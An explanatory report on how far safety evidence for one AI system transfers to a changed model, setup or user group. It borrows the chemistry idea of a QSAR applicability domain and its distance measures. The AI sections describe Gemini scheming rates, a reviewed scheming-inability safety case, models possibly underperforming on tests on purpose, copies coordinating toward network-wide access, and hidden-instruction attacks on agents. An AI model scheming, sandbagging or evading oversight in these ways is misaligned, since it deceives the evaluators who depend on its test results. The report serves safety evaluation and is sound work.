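# Measuring how far a new AI system lies outside the reach of existing safety evidence

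## What safety evidence covers, and what a new system changes

Safety evidence for an artificial intelligence (AI) system consists of the test results, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave), incident records and arguments that support a claim that the system is safe in some stated respect. Developers collect most of this evidence on one system at one time. When they later release a newer version, connect the system to more tools or offer it to different customers, somebody has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies. Rather than repeat every test after every change, large developers have rules for when an earlier assessment may stand. Applying these rules requires some judgment of how different the new system is, and there is no settled way to measure that.

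### The basic terms

A model is the trained network, which in most current products takes in text or images and produces text. A system is the model together with its tools, instructions, safeguards and the setting in which it is used. A customer-service chat window and a program that edits a company's code are two different systems, even if they use the same model. Safeguards are measures that developers add to prevent or catch harmful behaviour. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks from its models, refers to safeguards such as safety training and monitoring as "deployment mitigations".

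An evaluation is a structured test of a model or system. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes tests of a model's output alone from tests of what happens when people use the model. The second kind is often an uplift study, in which researchers compare how well participants do a task with and without the model's help. Both kinds provide a proxy for real-world risk. For biological risk, evaluators don't carry out an attack, but check whether the model supplies accurate laboratory information or shortens the planning in a hypothetical scenario, and infer the risk from the results.

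Some evaluations test for capabilities (what a system can do) and others for propensities (what it tends to do). Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* gives the ability to offer useful instructions for building a weapon as an example of a capability, and gender bias in rating job applications as an example of a propensity. Propensity results depend heavily on the circumstances of the test. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Google's Gemini models misbehaved in around 2–3% of simulated scenarios. The rate rose to as much as 8% when researchers used an automated auditor built for red-teaming. These rates apply to certain models, in a certain kind of scenario and under a certain amount of pressure, rather than to Gemini in general.

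Every safety result is limited in the same way, so a developer who wants to claim that a system is safe has to argue from limited results to a broader conclusion. Developers usually do this with a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate in a particular setting. It has a claim (this model cannot do a certain task), evidence (it failed these tests), and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

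Safety cases come from fields like aviation, rail and nuclear power. Engineers in these fields build to a fixed specification, and once they have validated a design, its safety case mostly holds until the design changes. Lee and colleagues point out that little of this carries over to AI. Developers discover a model's capabilities after training it. Its risks shift with fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), with scaffolding (the code around a model that lets it plan and use tools), and with where people use it. A firm that builds its product on another company's model may not learn that the supplier has changed it.

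### The DeepMind scheming case and its review

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro about scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. They argued that the model could not do severe damage even if its goals were bad, rather than trying to prove that its goals were good, which nobody knows how to do. They reasoned that to cause severe harm, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness. Situational awareness is roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and its ability to use that knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, so it lacked at least one of the two.

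In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument claim by claim over about four person-months. For each claim, they asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, and they graded the answer on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak confirmation that it lacks the kind of stealth that would matter in real use. For situational awareness, they likewise found moderate confirmation of claims about the specific behaviours tested and weak confirmation of claims about the general ability.

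Part of the gap comes from the tests. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tasks rely on the same trick: the model must notice that it cannot finish the job without editing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore count about three distinct tests rather than eleven. A model could also fail such tasks because it gives up easily or handles tools badly, or because it is underperforming on purpose, and DeepMind's case did not rule that out.

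The rest of the gap arises because DeepMind's evaluations tested only the language model. The reviewers' own description of a realistic deployment inside the company has eleven components, including the model, the people who set and review tasks, the software that assembles the prompt, a memory, access to tools, monitors and logs. The reviewers give reasons to doubt that an ability missing from the model must be missing from the whole system, which is the assumption that would justify testing the model alone. A prompt can contain facts about the model's surroundings that the tests required it to discover for itself, and a memory lets it collect more of them across sessions.

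The review team had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the case in a release decision or published it as research, so they held it to the stricter standard of a release decision. They did not put numbers on their grades because the underlying likelihoods were too subjective, and another reviewer might well have graded "mixed" where they graded "weak". But other reviewers would probably still find that confidence drops from the tasks to the deployment, because the drop follows from what DeepMind tested and what it did not.

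DeepMind said its case would cover "immediate successors" released within four months. Barrett and colleagues object that this boundary isn't based on a measurable criterion. The objection seems right, since a model released after two months may differ more from Gemini 2.5 Pro than one released after ten. The reviewers also note that this case is awkward because developers are working hard to improve planning, creativity and situational awareness, which customers want. They ask for explicit boundaries based on model version, deployment context and capability thresholds. When Gemini 3 Pro arrived in November 2025, Google ran the tests again instead of relying on the old results. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the new scores as three of eleven situational-awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges.

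Some other safety documents come closer to what the reviewers want. Anthropic based the argument in its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) mainly on evidence from one model, Claude Opus 4, and set out the conditions under which the argument would also cover a later model with similar capabilities and a similar risk profile. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.1 met them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate headings for the scope and the key assumptions of its loss-of-control risk assessment. Stating the scope is better than giving a date, but someone must still decide how similar a new system has to be for the evidence to apply.

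### Three ways to leave the tested range

Existing safety evidence can apply less well to a system when the model changes, the setup around the model changes, or new people start using the system for new purposes.

*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports a notable increase in scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models compared with Gemini 2.5, so a propensity result can become outdated within a generation, even in one company's product line. Systems often differ by much less than a generation. Google ran its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro than the one it released, and relied on those results after limited extra testing of the final version. It also took into account preliminary results from a laboratory trial in which novices had worked with several language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both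 decisions rely on transfer, meaning that a safety result found on one system also holds on another. Both may be sound, but the two versions of Gemini 3 Pro are plainly closer to each other than Gemini 3 Pro is to the models in the trial, and a good distance measure would quantify that difference.

A change of setup is easier to overlook, because the product keeps the same name. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives results for two configurations of the model, labelled SA and MA, which appear to stand for single-agent and multi-agent. The results were similar in conversation, where users who tried to talk the model out of its refusals succeeded at a rate of 0.01 in one configuration and 0.02 in the other. For work as an agent, where the model carries out tasks with tools, the card gives results only for SA. Its violation rate was 0.30 on AgentHarm, a set of harmful agent tasks, and attackers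 who hid instructions in material that the agent would read succeeded at a rate of 0.33.

The blank should not be filled with the figures beside it, even though the conversation results are so close. Barrett and colleagues observe that many copies of a model, each with modest permissions, may together have close to administrator access to a whole network, and could coordinate in ways that a single copy cannot. The setup also includes safeguards. xAI describes an input filter that refuses almost all direct requests about restricted chemical and biological knowledge, and a result obtained with that filter running is a poor guide to how the same model behaves without it.

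An uplift result from one group of users may also mean little for another, even when the model and setup are the same. Outside testers told Google that Gemini 3 Pro might save time for technically trained people seeking chemical or biological help, but that less trained people got minimal and sometimes negative benefit. CSET cites a 2024 study of biological attack planning, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest at the research organisation RAND, in which differences in participants' expertise were more likely than access to a language model to affect their success.

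Users also find things that evaluators missed. Chan recalls that people discovered chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons in steps before it answers, only after GPT-3's release, and that it brought large, unexpected gains on many tasks. The scope of a deployment can also be unclear. DeepMind's case covered "internal deployment", and its reviewers could not determine whether that meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

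The three changes often occur together, but a measure of distance must detect each of them. A measure that compared only models would put the distance between Grok 4.20's two configurations at zero.

### Inside and outside the range

Suppose a parent marks a child's height on a door frame every birthday from the fourth to the tenth, except the seventh, when the family is away. The marks run from 102 cm to 138 cm, about 6 cm a year. A straight line through them gives 120 cm for the missing birthday, which will be nearly right. The same line gives 258 cm for the thirtieth birthday, which is far too tall. The estimate for seven is interpolation, a prediction within the range the data cover, and the estimate for thirty is extrapolation, a prediction outside that range. The arithmetic is the same for both, and the parent couldn't find the error by studying the marks, because nothing in them shows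 that growth stops.

Children can also differ in ways other than age. The marks are a poor guide to the height of the seven-year-old next door if both of that child's parents are very tall. Whether a case counts as near depends on which features one compares, and there is no agreed list of the features that matter for AI systems.

Suppose an evaluator has results for a reference set of systems *R* and wants to make a claim about a new system *s*. The claim concerns an endpoint, which is the exact property at issue, such as the rate of compliance with harmful requests. The evaluator needs to know how large the distance *d*(*s*, *R*) is between the new system and the reference set, and above what cut-off *t* the old results should stop counting towards a claim about that endpoint. Chemists who predict the toxicity of untested substances have worked on the same question for decades. They call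 the region in which a prediction method gives results of a stated reliability its applicability domain.

The distance *d* comes from measuring systems, but setting the cut-off *t* requires knowing how quickly predictions get worse as the distance grows and how much error the decision can tolerate. Chan proposes one way to measure the errors. A developer submits a model to a regulator along with the results of some evaluations. The regulator then builds further evaluations, describes them to the developer, and asks for predictions of the results without letting the developer run the tests. A developer who does little better than chance on yes-or-no questions does not understand how the results generalise and should not extrapolate from them. Chan's proposal concerns new tests of the same model, but the exercise would work as well with old tests on a new model. The cut-off will also differ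 by endpoint. Refusal rates in conversation might carry over to a setup where results on agent tasks do not.

A large distance means that evidence is missing, not that the system is dangerous, and a system at a small distance can still be unsafe. Grok 4.20 in its SA configuration is at distance zero from its own test results, which include a violation rate of 0.30 on harmful agent tasks. In a roughly opposite example, Google could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the capability level at which it would give meaningful help towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, but further analysis confirmed that it had not. Barrett and colleagues likewise argue only that DeepMind's case does not justify its conclusion as stated, and do not attempt to show that severe harm will occur.

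A lack of safety evidence calls for more tests, whereas evidence that a system is dangerous is a reason to add safeguards or hold it back. When the possible harm is severe, a developer may sensibly treat a system as dangerous until the tests are done. Google, for example, applies mitigations to any model for which it cannot rule out a critical capability. Whether to take such precautions depends on how much risk the developer will accept while waiting, which a measure of the system's distance from existing evidence cannot determine.

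## The applicability domain in chemistry

Regulators have to judge far more chemicals than laboratories have tested. Companies have registered about 350,000 compounds worldwide, but only 110 to 140 of them have been assessed for harm to the developing nervous system, according to *Toward In Silico NAMs Analysis of Thyroid Disruption Leading to Developmental Neurotoxicity* (Judzinska, Nisterenko and colleagues, 2026). The accepted tests need at least 20 pregnant rats at each of three doses, plus a control group, and results arrive on average 15 months after the contract is signed. *Perspective on applicability of data-driven machine learning computational new approach methodologies* (Piir, Sild and colleagues, 2026) adds ethical objections as a reason for wanting an alternative. Regulators would like a way to estimate a test's result without running it.

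### Predicting toxicity from structure

A quantitative structure-activity relationship, or QSAR, is a statistical model that makes such estimates from a substance's structure. It relies on the premise that substances with similar structures behave similarly. The modeller starts with a reference set of tested substances, which chemists usually call the training set, and records one or more descriptors for each substance. Descriptors are measured or calculated features such as molecular weight. The modeller then fits a formula that links the descriptors to the endpoint, and applies it to untested substances. Qualitative versions, such as a rule that flags any substance containing a certain group of atoms, are called SARs. The spelling "(Q)SAR" covers both.

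One of the simplest QSARs predicts how poisonous a substance is to fish from how readily it dissolves in fat. The endpoint is the LC50, the concentration in water that kills half the fish within 96 hours, so a lower LC50 means a more toxic substance. The descriptor is Kow, the ratio of the substance's concentration in octanol, an oily alcohol that stands in for fat, to its concentration in water when the two liquids are in contact. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Toxicities to Vibrio fischeri and Fish*, fitted a straight line to 121 substances, among them alkanes, alcohols, ethers and ketones:

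log(1/LC50) = 0.883 × log Kow + 1.16

The LC50 here is in moles per litre. A substance with a log Kow of 2, which is a hundred times more concentrated in octanol than in water, has a predicted LC50 of about 1.2 millimoles per litre. At a log Kow of 3, the prediction falls to about 0.16 millimoles per litre. The line accounts for 94% of the variation in toxicity among the 121 substances, and its predictions are typically off by about a factor of two.

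The line fits so well because these substances all kill by narcosis. They build up in cell membranes and disrupt them, without reacting with any particular molecule in the body. For most of them, fish die when the concentration in the body reaches roughly 2 to 8 millimoles per kilogram. The substances differ mainly in how readily they move from the water into the fish, which Kow predicts well.

### The five OECD principles

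In the early 2000s, agencies in different countries, and sometimes within one country, treated QSARs very differently and had no common way to assess them. The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship [(Q)SAR] Models* (2007) traces its principles to a set proposed at a workshop that two industry associations held in Setubal, Portugal, in March 2002. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose work includes harmonising chemical safety testing, then set up an expert group. The group tested the principles in eleven case studies, on models for endpoints such as acute fish toxicity and cancer, and merged two principles about validation into one. Member countries adopted the resulting five principles in November 2004.

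The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* list the information that should come with a model:

1. an exact statement of the endpoint
2. an algorithm described without ambiguity
3. a stated applicability domain
4. suitable statistics on the model's goodness-of-fit, robustness and predictivity
5. where one can be given, a mechanistic interpretation

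The endpoint needs defining because laboratories can measure what sounds like the same property in different ways. "Toxic to fish" would be too vague, but the death of half the fish within 96 hours is fairly exact. Ideally all the data would come from one protocol, but the OECD accepts that this is rarely feasible. Wang and colleagues pooled results for four species of fish after checking that the results were closely correlated across species.

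An unambiguous algorithm lets other people reproduce the predictions. Anyone can do this with the equation above, but companies that sell QSAR software do not always publish their algorithms, and the OECD expects this to make regulators less likely to accept their models.

Goodness-of-fit, robustness and predictivity are easy to confuse. A model has a good fit if its predictions match the data for the substances used to build it. It is robust if its predictions stay about the same when the modeller drops a few of those substances and fits it again. Predictivity, which regulators mostly care about, is accuracy on substances not used to build the model. The 94% for the fish equation measures only fit.

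A mechanistic interpretation explains why the descriptors are related to the endpoint, as narcosis explains the link between Kow and fish deaths. The OECD asks for one only "if possible" because it did not want to reject useful models whose mechanism nobody understands, but it did want evidence that the modeller had looked for one.

The five principles set no pass mark, and each national authority decides what is good enough for its own purposes. The principles have lasted well. *AlvaQSAR* (2026), which presents a new web platform for toxicity predictions, still treats them as the core expectations for a valid model.

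### The definition and its parts

The standard definition of the applicability domain comes from the 2005 report of a workshop held by ECVAM, the European Commission's centre for alternatives to animal testing. Netzeva and colleagues defined the domain as the "response and chemical structure space" in which a model "makes predictions with a given reliability". The OECD uses the same definition in its guidance.

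Each model has its own applicability domain, so two models built from the same substances can have different domains because they use different descriptors or statistics. Being inside the domain does not guarantee a correct prediction. The OECD warns that a substance can appear to be inside and still get a bad prediction, or appear to be outside and get a good one.

"A given reliability" means that somebody has to choose how much error to accept before the domain's boundary can be drawn. Phenols and anilines show why this choice matters. They act by a slightly stronger form of narcosis, and Wang and colleagues fitted a separate line to them: log(1/LC50) = 0.638 × log Kow + 2.50. By this equation, a typical phenol with a log Kow of 2 is about seven times as toxic as the original equation predicts, and one with a log Kow of 4 is a little over twice as toxic. A regulator who can tolerate a tenfold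 error could count both phenols as inside the original model's domain, but one who can tolerate only a threefold error could include only the second.

The OECD describes a trade-off in which a narrower domain gives more reliable predictions but covers fewer substances. Many methods set the boundary using only the positions of the reference substances, on the assumption that predictions among them are good enough. In 2007 the OECD still listed confidence limits for the domain as a topic for future research.

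The "space" in the definition is really several spaces, and a substance can be inside one and outside another.

The descriptor domain is the range of descriptor values in the reference set. The OECD's example is a model that predicts the narcotic effect of alcohols from their molecular weight, using data on ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol. Pentanol is inside the domain because its molecular weight is between those of butanol and hexanol. Methanol is lighter than any alcohol in the set and octanol is heavier, so both are outside, even though they belong to the same chemical family.

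The structural domain consists of the groups of atoms, or fragments, that occur in the reference set. Some programs issue a warning when a new substance contains a fragment absent from that set. This check can miss unfamiliar combinations of familiar fragments. Plain hydrocarbon chains harm aquatic life by narcosis, and they still do so with a halogen atom, such as chlorine, added. Simple esters also act by narcosis. But a halogen atom next to an ester's carbonyl group makes the molecule react with large molecules in the body, which sharply increases its toxicity.

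The response domain is the range of endpoint values in the data used to fit the model. If a model was fitted only to mildly toxic substances, there is little reason to trust its prediction of extreme toxicity. This domain is awkward to use because the assessor has only the predicted response of an untested substance to compare with the range.

The mechanistic domain covers the substances that cause the effect in the same way. It depends heavily on the endpoint. Phenols and anilines are different chemical classes, yet one model can predict the toxicity of both to fish. The same grouping fails for mutations, because anilines and their relatives have considerable potential to cause them and phenols do not. The mechanism can also change partway along a series, as it does in one family of aldehydes once the molecules have more than ten carbon atoms. Metabolism can turn some dihydroxybenzenes into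 highly reactive quinones, so the modeller has described a different substance from the one that does the damage. According to the OECD, such cases are usually the hardest to identify in advance.

The checks can be combined. The OECD describes a procedure by Dimitrov and colleagues (2005) that tests a substance's physical properties, then its structure, then its mechanism, then its likely metabolism. Predictions are more reliable for substances that pass all four tests, but fewer substances pass.

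### A reactive substance with the same descriptor value

Suppose a substance has a log Kow of 2 and also binds to proteins. The fish equation predicts an LC50 of 1.2 millimoles per litre, the same as for a simple alcohol with that log Kow. If the substance actually kills half the fish at 0.012 millimoles per litre, it is a hundred times as toxic as predicted.

Toxicologists call this figure the toxic ratio, the predicted LC50 divided by the measured one. Wang and colleagues follow the convention that a ratio above ten suggests something more than narcosis. Among the kinds of substance they used to fit the line, only one in 122 exceeded it. They had removed poorly fitting substances before fitting, which favors a low count, but reactive classes exceeded ten far more often. The ratio was above ten for seven of eight simple aldehydes and for 16 of 22 α,β-unsaturated esters, a class that includes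 the acrylates used in paints and plastics.

The imagined substance and the alcohol have the same log Kow, so the distance between them is zero and no cut-off *t* can exclude one and keep the other. Neither data on more alcohols nor a better distance formula would help, because log Kow contains no information about whether a substance reacts with proteins. The modeller has to get that information from another source.

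The OECD suggests either refining the model until it predicts such outliers, or writing a rule that excludes them. Both remedies require someone to notice the outliers first. Exclusion rules can also be too broad. Wang and colleagues examined 20 α,β-unsaturated alcohols and found toxic ratios above ten in half of them, so a rule against the whole class would discard many usable predictions. Neighbouring atoms can also affect toxicity. In tert-butyl acrylate, a bulky group beside the reactive part of the molecule reduces its toxicity. Setting the mechanistic domain therefore still takes a good deal of expert judgment.

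Substances with a log Kow above 7 are also often much less toxic than the same equation predicts, but this failure can be detected from the descriptor. These substances barely dissolve in water, and a 96-hour test may end before enough has entered the fish. Wang and colleagues left them out when fitting the line, and a simple check on the range of log Kow would catch any new ones. *An Integrated Approach Combining Regulatory Tests in tg(cyp19a1b:GFP) Zebrafish Embryos* (2026) applied a similar model to ten bisphenols, a family of chemicals used in plastics. Because the model's formal domain stops at 4 on a related scale of fat solubility, the researchers marked predictions for bisphenols with a log Kow above 4 as less certain. Seven of the ten predictions were within a factor of four of the measured value, but one bisphenol was about thirty times less toxic than predicted.

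### What an assessor checks

Agencies learned from years of regulatory use that a valid model can still produce an unacceptable prediction. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore has separate checklists for the model, for each prediction, and for results that combine several predictions.

The model checklist has ten items, grouped under the five principles. The assessor checks the source and quality of the experimental data, whether the algorithm is fully described, and whether the model is available to use. Under predictivity, the assessor checks that the developer did not use the final test substances to build the model, since any overlap makes the model look better than it is. Only one item covers the applicability domain, which the developer must have defined, along with any other known limitations, clearly enough for someone else to work out where a given substance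 falls. The OECD does not prescribe a method for doing so.

The checklist for predictions is new and has four principles of its own: the input should be correct, the substance should be within the domain, the prediction should be reliable, and the outcome should suit the regulatory purpose. If a substance is clearly outside the domain, the assessor should normally stop there, though an exception might be made when a number is needed and the experiment is technically impossible. Substances that are near the boundary, or whose position is unclear, go on to the reliability check.

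That check has six items. The assessor tries to reproduce the prediction, and considers how accurate the model is overall and whether the prediction agrees with other evidence. The assessor also looks at whether the substance falls in a thinly populated part of the reference set, and how well the model has done on similar substances, preferably ones not used to build it. The sixth item is mechanism and metabolism. For instance, if a model predicts that a substance known to bind to proteins will not cause skin allergy, the OECD wants an explanation before anyone relies on the prediction. In the fish example, an assessor who knew, or could predict, that the substance was reactive would catch the problem by asking a similar question, even if the developer had defined the domain purely as a range of log Kow.

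A prediction that a substance is harmless needs particular care when the model works by recognising dangerous fragments. The model may find none because the substance contains none, or because its reference set doesn't include the dangerous fragment that the substance contains.

The OECD is not entirely consistent about whether assessors must reject a prediction that falls outside a model's domain. It tells them to set aside predictions that are clearly outside, but it also lets them accept some of these if there is other evidence that they are reliable. For example, new test results might show that the model performs well on similar substances beyond its original boundary. This exception seems sensible, since the boundary may only reflect the data that existed when the developer built the model. The OECD also says that a thorough check of one prediction may offer more insight than the model's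 general domain.

A reliable prediction may still not settle the regulatory question. If a rule depends on whether a substance's solubility in water is above or below 0.10 milligrams per litre, a highly uncertain prediction of 0.09 doesn't establish which side of the threshold the substance is on.

Assessors rate the uncertainty of each item as low, medium or high, and unmet or undocumented items count as high unless there is a good justification. An acceptable prediction should generally meet all the most heavily weighted items with low or medium uncertainty. The OECD sets no numerical thresholds, because scientists have not agreed on any and the right ones would vary with the property and the purpose. Some of its experts also wanted guidance on how to measure a model's accuracy on new substances, but the group left this out, again for lack of scientific consensus.

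### How often modellers define a domain

In *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, Evangelista and Papa (2025) reviewed 86 models published between 2010 and 2024 that predict whether chemicals interfere with the thyroid hormone system. The developers of 32 of these models (about 37%) had not explicitly defined an applicability domain, which Evangelista and Papa call alarming.

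The figure slightly overstates the problem. Four of the 32 models covered only polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a well-defined family of industrial pollutants, or a group of their close derivatives, and nobody would expect those models to work on anything else. But the same review found that developers had tested 83 of the 86 models on substances they had not used to build them. They nearly always reported a model's accuracy, but much less often said which substances that accuracy applied to. According to the OECD, accuracy statistics are meaningful only for chemicals within the domain.

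Other reviews have found wider gaps. Judzinska and colleagues scored 178 thyroid-related models against criteria from the 2023 framework, and only 32, or 18%, met them all. A model could fail for something as small as an unreported software setting, so the failures don't show how many models lacked a defined domain. Piir and colleagues examined articles on machine-learning models for a range of toxic effects, published from 2018 to 2023. About 17% of the articles offered a model that a reader could use directly, as software or a web service. Another 22% gave enough information to rebuild or run the model, at least in principle, and 61% did neither. An assessor who cannot run a model cannot reproduce its predictions and may struggle to tell whether a new substance is inside its domain.

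When developers define a domain, they most often use leverage, which measures how far a substance's descriptor values lie from the centre of the reference set. Evangelista and Papa found it in about 44% of models. Leverage is quick to calculate and gives a clear answer, but the OECD cautions that a substance with low leverage can still be outside the domain, for example because it contains a toxic group of atoms that the reference set lacks. In the fish example, the reactive substance and the alcohol would have the same leverage if it were calculated from log Kow alone.

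## Measuring how far a case lies from the tested cases

Leverage is one of several ways chemists measure how far a new substance lies from the reference set. Evangelista and Papa point out that no method is universally accepted. A substance can be inside the domain by one method and outside it by another. Most methods combine a distance measure with a threshold, and changing the threshold can alter the result as much as changing the distance measure.

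### Ranges and hulls

The simplest check is the descriptor range, which requires minⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ maxⱼ for every descriptor j. The domain is a rectangle with two descriptors and a box with more. The most extreme reference substances set its edges, so a single unusual substance can greatly enlarge it. Sahigara's doctoral thesis, *Tools for Prediction of Environmental Properties of Chemicals by QSAR/QSPR within REACH*, shows this with 50 simulated points, 48 in a cluster and two far from it and from each other. Much of the box around all 50 is empty.

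A box also ignores correlation between descriptors. Suppose the heavier substances in a reference set all dissolve readily in fat. A heavy substance that does not is unlike anything tested, but its weight and its solubility may each fall within the ranges of the reference set. Modellers can reduce this problem by using principal component analysis to rotate the axes to follow the directions in which the data vary most, then drawing the box along the new axes.

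The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every reference substance. With two descriptors, it is shaped like a rubber band stretched around the points. It consists of every weighted average Σwᵢxᵢ of the reference substances with non-negative weights that add up to one. The hull excludes the empty corners of the box but includes any gap in the middle, such as all the space between the four separate clusters in Sahigara's second simulated data set. The hull also becomes hard to compute as the number of descriptors grows.

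### Leverage and distance from the centre

The formula for leverage is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Here X is a table with one row for each reference substance and one column for each descriptor, plus a column of ones, and x is the matching row for the new substance. The average leverage within the reference set is always (p + 1)/n, for p descriptors and n substances. The usual warning value is three times that average, 3(p + 1)/n. *Machine Learning Prediction of Transthyretin Binding for Thyroid Hormone Transport Disruption* (Hou, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used this warning value, which came to 0.08 with 25 descriptors and about 1,000 reference substances.

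With one descriptor, the formula reduces to h = 1/n + (x − m)²/Σ(xᵢ − m)², where m is the mean. Suppose the reference set has ten substances with log Kow values of 1.0, 1.5 and so on up to 5.5. The mean is 3.25, the squared deviations add up to 20.625, and the warning value is 3 × 2/10 = 0.6. A new substance at 6.0 has a leverage of 0.1 + 2.75²/20.625 = 0.47, which is below the warning value, but it is still outside the tested range because its log Kow is above 5.5. A substance at 7.0 has a leverage of 0.78 and is outside by both measures.

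Leverage comes from linear regression, which is why it allows this small extrapolation. If points scatter around a fitted line with a typical error of s, a new prediction with leverage h has a typical error of s√(1 + h). That is 1.05s at the centre of the ten substances, 1.21s at 6.0 and 1.33s at 7.0. The increase is modest, but the calculation assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data. The fish toxicity equation often fails above a log Kow of 7, yet a substance at 7.5 could easily have an acceptable leverage in a reference set that stops at 7.

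The Mahalanobis distance is closely related:

d = √((x − m)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m))

S is the covariance matrix, which records how widely each descriptor varies and how the descriptors vary together. If two descriptors have a correlation of 0.9, a substance 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on both has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.5. A substance 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on one and 1.5 below it on the other has a distance of 6.7. The Euclidean (straight-line) distance is the same for both.

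Leverage is a linear function of the squared Mahalanobis distance, h = 1/n + d²/(n − 1). Both measure distance from the centre of the reference set, so both fail if no tested substances lie near that centre. Suppose five of the ten substances lay between 1.0 and 1.4 and the other five between 5.1 and 5.5. A new substance at 3.25 would then have the lowest possible leverage, 0.1, although the nearest tested substance would be 1.85 units away.

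Modellers have no agreed threshold for these distances. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, tried five, and Sahigara's thesis sets the warning leverage at 2.5 times the average instead of three. Applied to the original ten evenly spaced substances, the rules give quite different limits:

| Threshold | Highest log Kow inside | Substance at 6.0 | Substance at 7.0 |
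|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance plus half a standard deviation | 4.9 | outside | outside |
| 95th percentile of distances | 5.5 | outside | outside |
| Largest distance in the reference set | 5.5 | outside | outside |
| Twice the mean distance | 5.75 | outside | outside |
| 2.5 times the average leverage | 6.1 | inside | outside |
| Three times the average leverage | 6.5 | inside | outside |
| Three times the mean distance | 7.0 | inside | inside |

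Every row uses the same distance from the same centre. The strictest rule even puts four of the ten tested substances outside. The choice of threshold also affects the result in real data. When Sahigara and colleagues applied the five thresholds to Mahalanobis distances for 108 test substances, the number outside ranged from none to 27.

### Distance from the nearest tested cases

A modeller can detect a gap in the middle of the reference set by measuring the distance to the nearest tested substances instead of to the centre. The usual method averages the distances to the k nearest neighbours, often 3 or 5, and compares the result with the same average for each reference substance. A common threshold is the 95th percentile of the reference substances' averages.

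One threshold for the whole set works badly if some regions are crowded and others sparse. A distance that is normal between substances in a sparse region may be a warning sign in a crowded one. Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues (2013), in *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain*, therefore give each reference substance its own threshold. The method has four steps:

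1. For each reference substance, average the distances to its k nearest neighbours.
2. Take the quartiles Q1 and Q3 of these averages and compute a reference value, Q3 + 1.5(Q3 − Q1).
3. For each reference substance i, set the threshold tᵢ to the mean distance to all the neighbours that lie within the reference value.
4. Count the new substance as inside if its distance to at least one reference substance i is no more than tᵢ.

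A reference substance with no neighbours within the reference value gets the smallest threshold in the set, so an isolated outlier enlarges the domain very little. The method also gives a rough grade of reliability by counting the reference substances whose thresholds the new substance meets. For the ten evenly spaced substances with k = 2, every threshold is 0.5. A new substance at 3.2 meets two thresholds, a substance at 6.0 only just meets one, and a substance at 7.0 meets none. Sahigara and colleagues found that the choice of k makes little difference unless k is very small, and they suggest using the cube root of the number of reference substances.

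Chemists can also compare structures directly. They describe each substance by a fingerprint, a list recording which of a fixed set of fragments it contains. The Tanimoto similarity of two substances is

T = c/(a + b − c)

where a and b are the numbers of fragments in each substance and c is the number they share. If one has 20 fragments, the other has 25, and they share 15, the similarity is 15/30 = 0.5. Identical fingerprints give 1 and fingerprints with nothing in common give 0.

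Tanimoto similarity gives every fragment the same weight, whether or not it affects the endpoint. Two substances that share nearly all their fragments therefore score as similar, even if only one contains the fragment that makes it reactive. The score also depends on the list of fragments used, so thresholds from one study do not apply in another. *GenoITS* (Vallés-Pardo, Serrano-Candelas et al., 2024), a system for predicting damage to genes, accepts a substance if its similarity to any reference substance exceeds 0.528. *QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding* (Toma, Gadaleta et al., 2018) used a different fingerprint and required only an average similarity of 0.1 to the whole reference set.

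Density estimates use all the reference substances, but give the near ones more weight. The modeller places a small bell curve over each reference substance and adds the curves up. For one descriptor, the density is

f(x) = (1/nw) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/w)

where K is the bell curve and w is its width. A new substance is outside if the density at its position is lower than at nearly all the reference substances. With a width of 0.5, the density at the ends of the ten-substance set is 0.14. At 6.0 it is 0.06, so the substance that passed on leverage fails on density.

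Density estimates can follow clusters and leave out the gaps between them, but they are sensitive to the width of the curves used. Curves that are too narrow split the domain into separate regions around single substances, and curves that are too wide fill in the gaps. Neighbour distances and densities also become less informative as more descriptors are added, because a limited number of substances can cover only a tiny part of a space with many dimensions.

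### Disagreement among models

All the measures so far depend only on descriptors or fragments. For a given reference set and descriptors, a substance has the same leverage whether the endpoint is death in fish or mutation in bacteria. Alternatively, the modeller can build several models for the endpoint, for example by training each on a different sample of the reference substances or by using different statistical methods, and see how much their predictions differ. The usual measure is the standard deviation of the M predictions, √(Σ(ŷₘ − ȳ)²/(M − 1)), where ȳ is their average.

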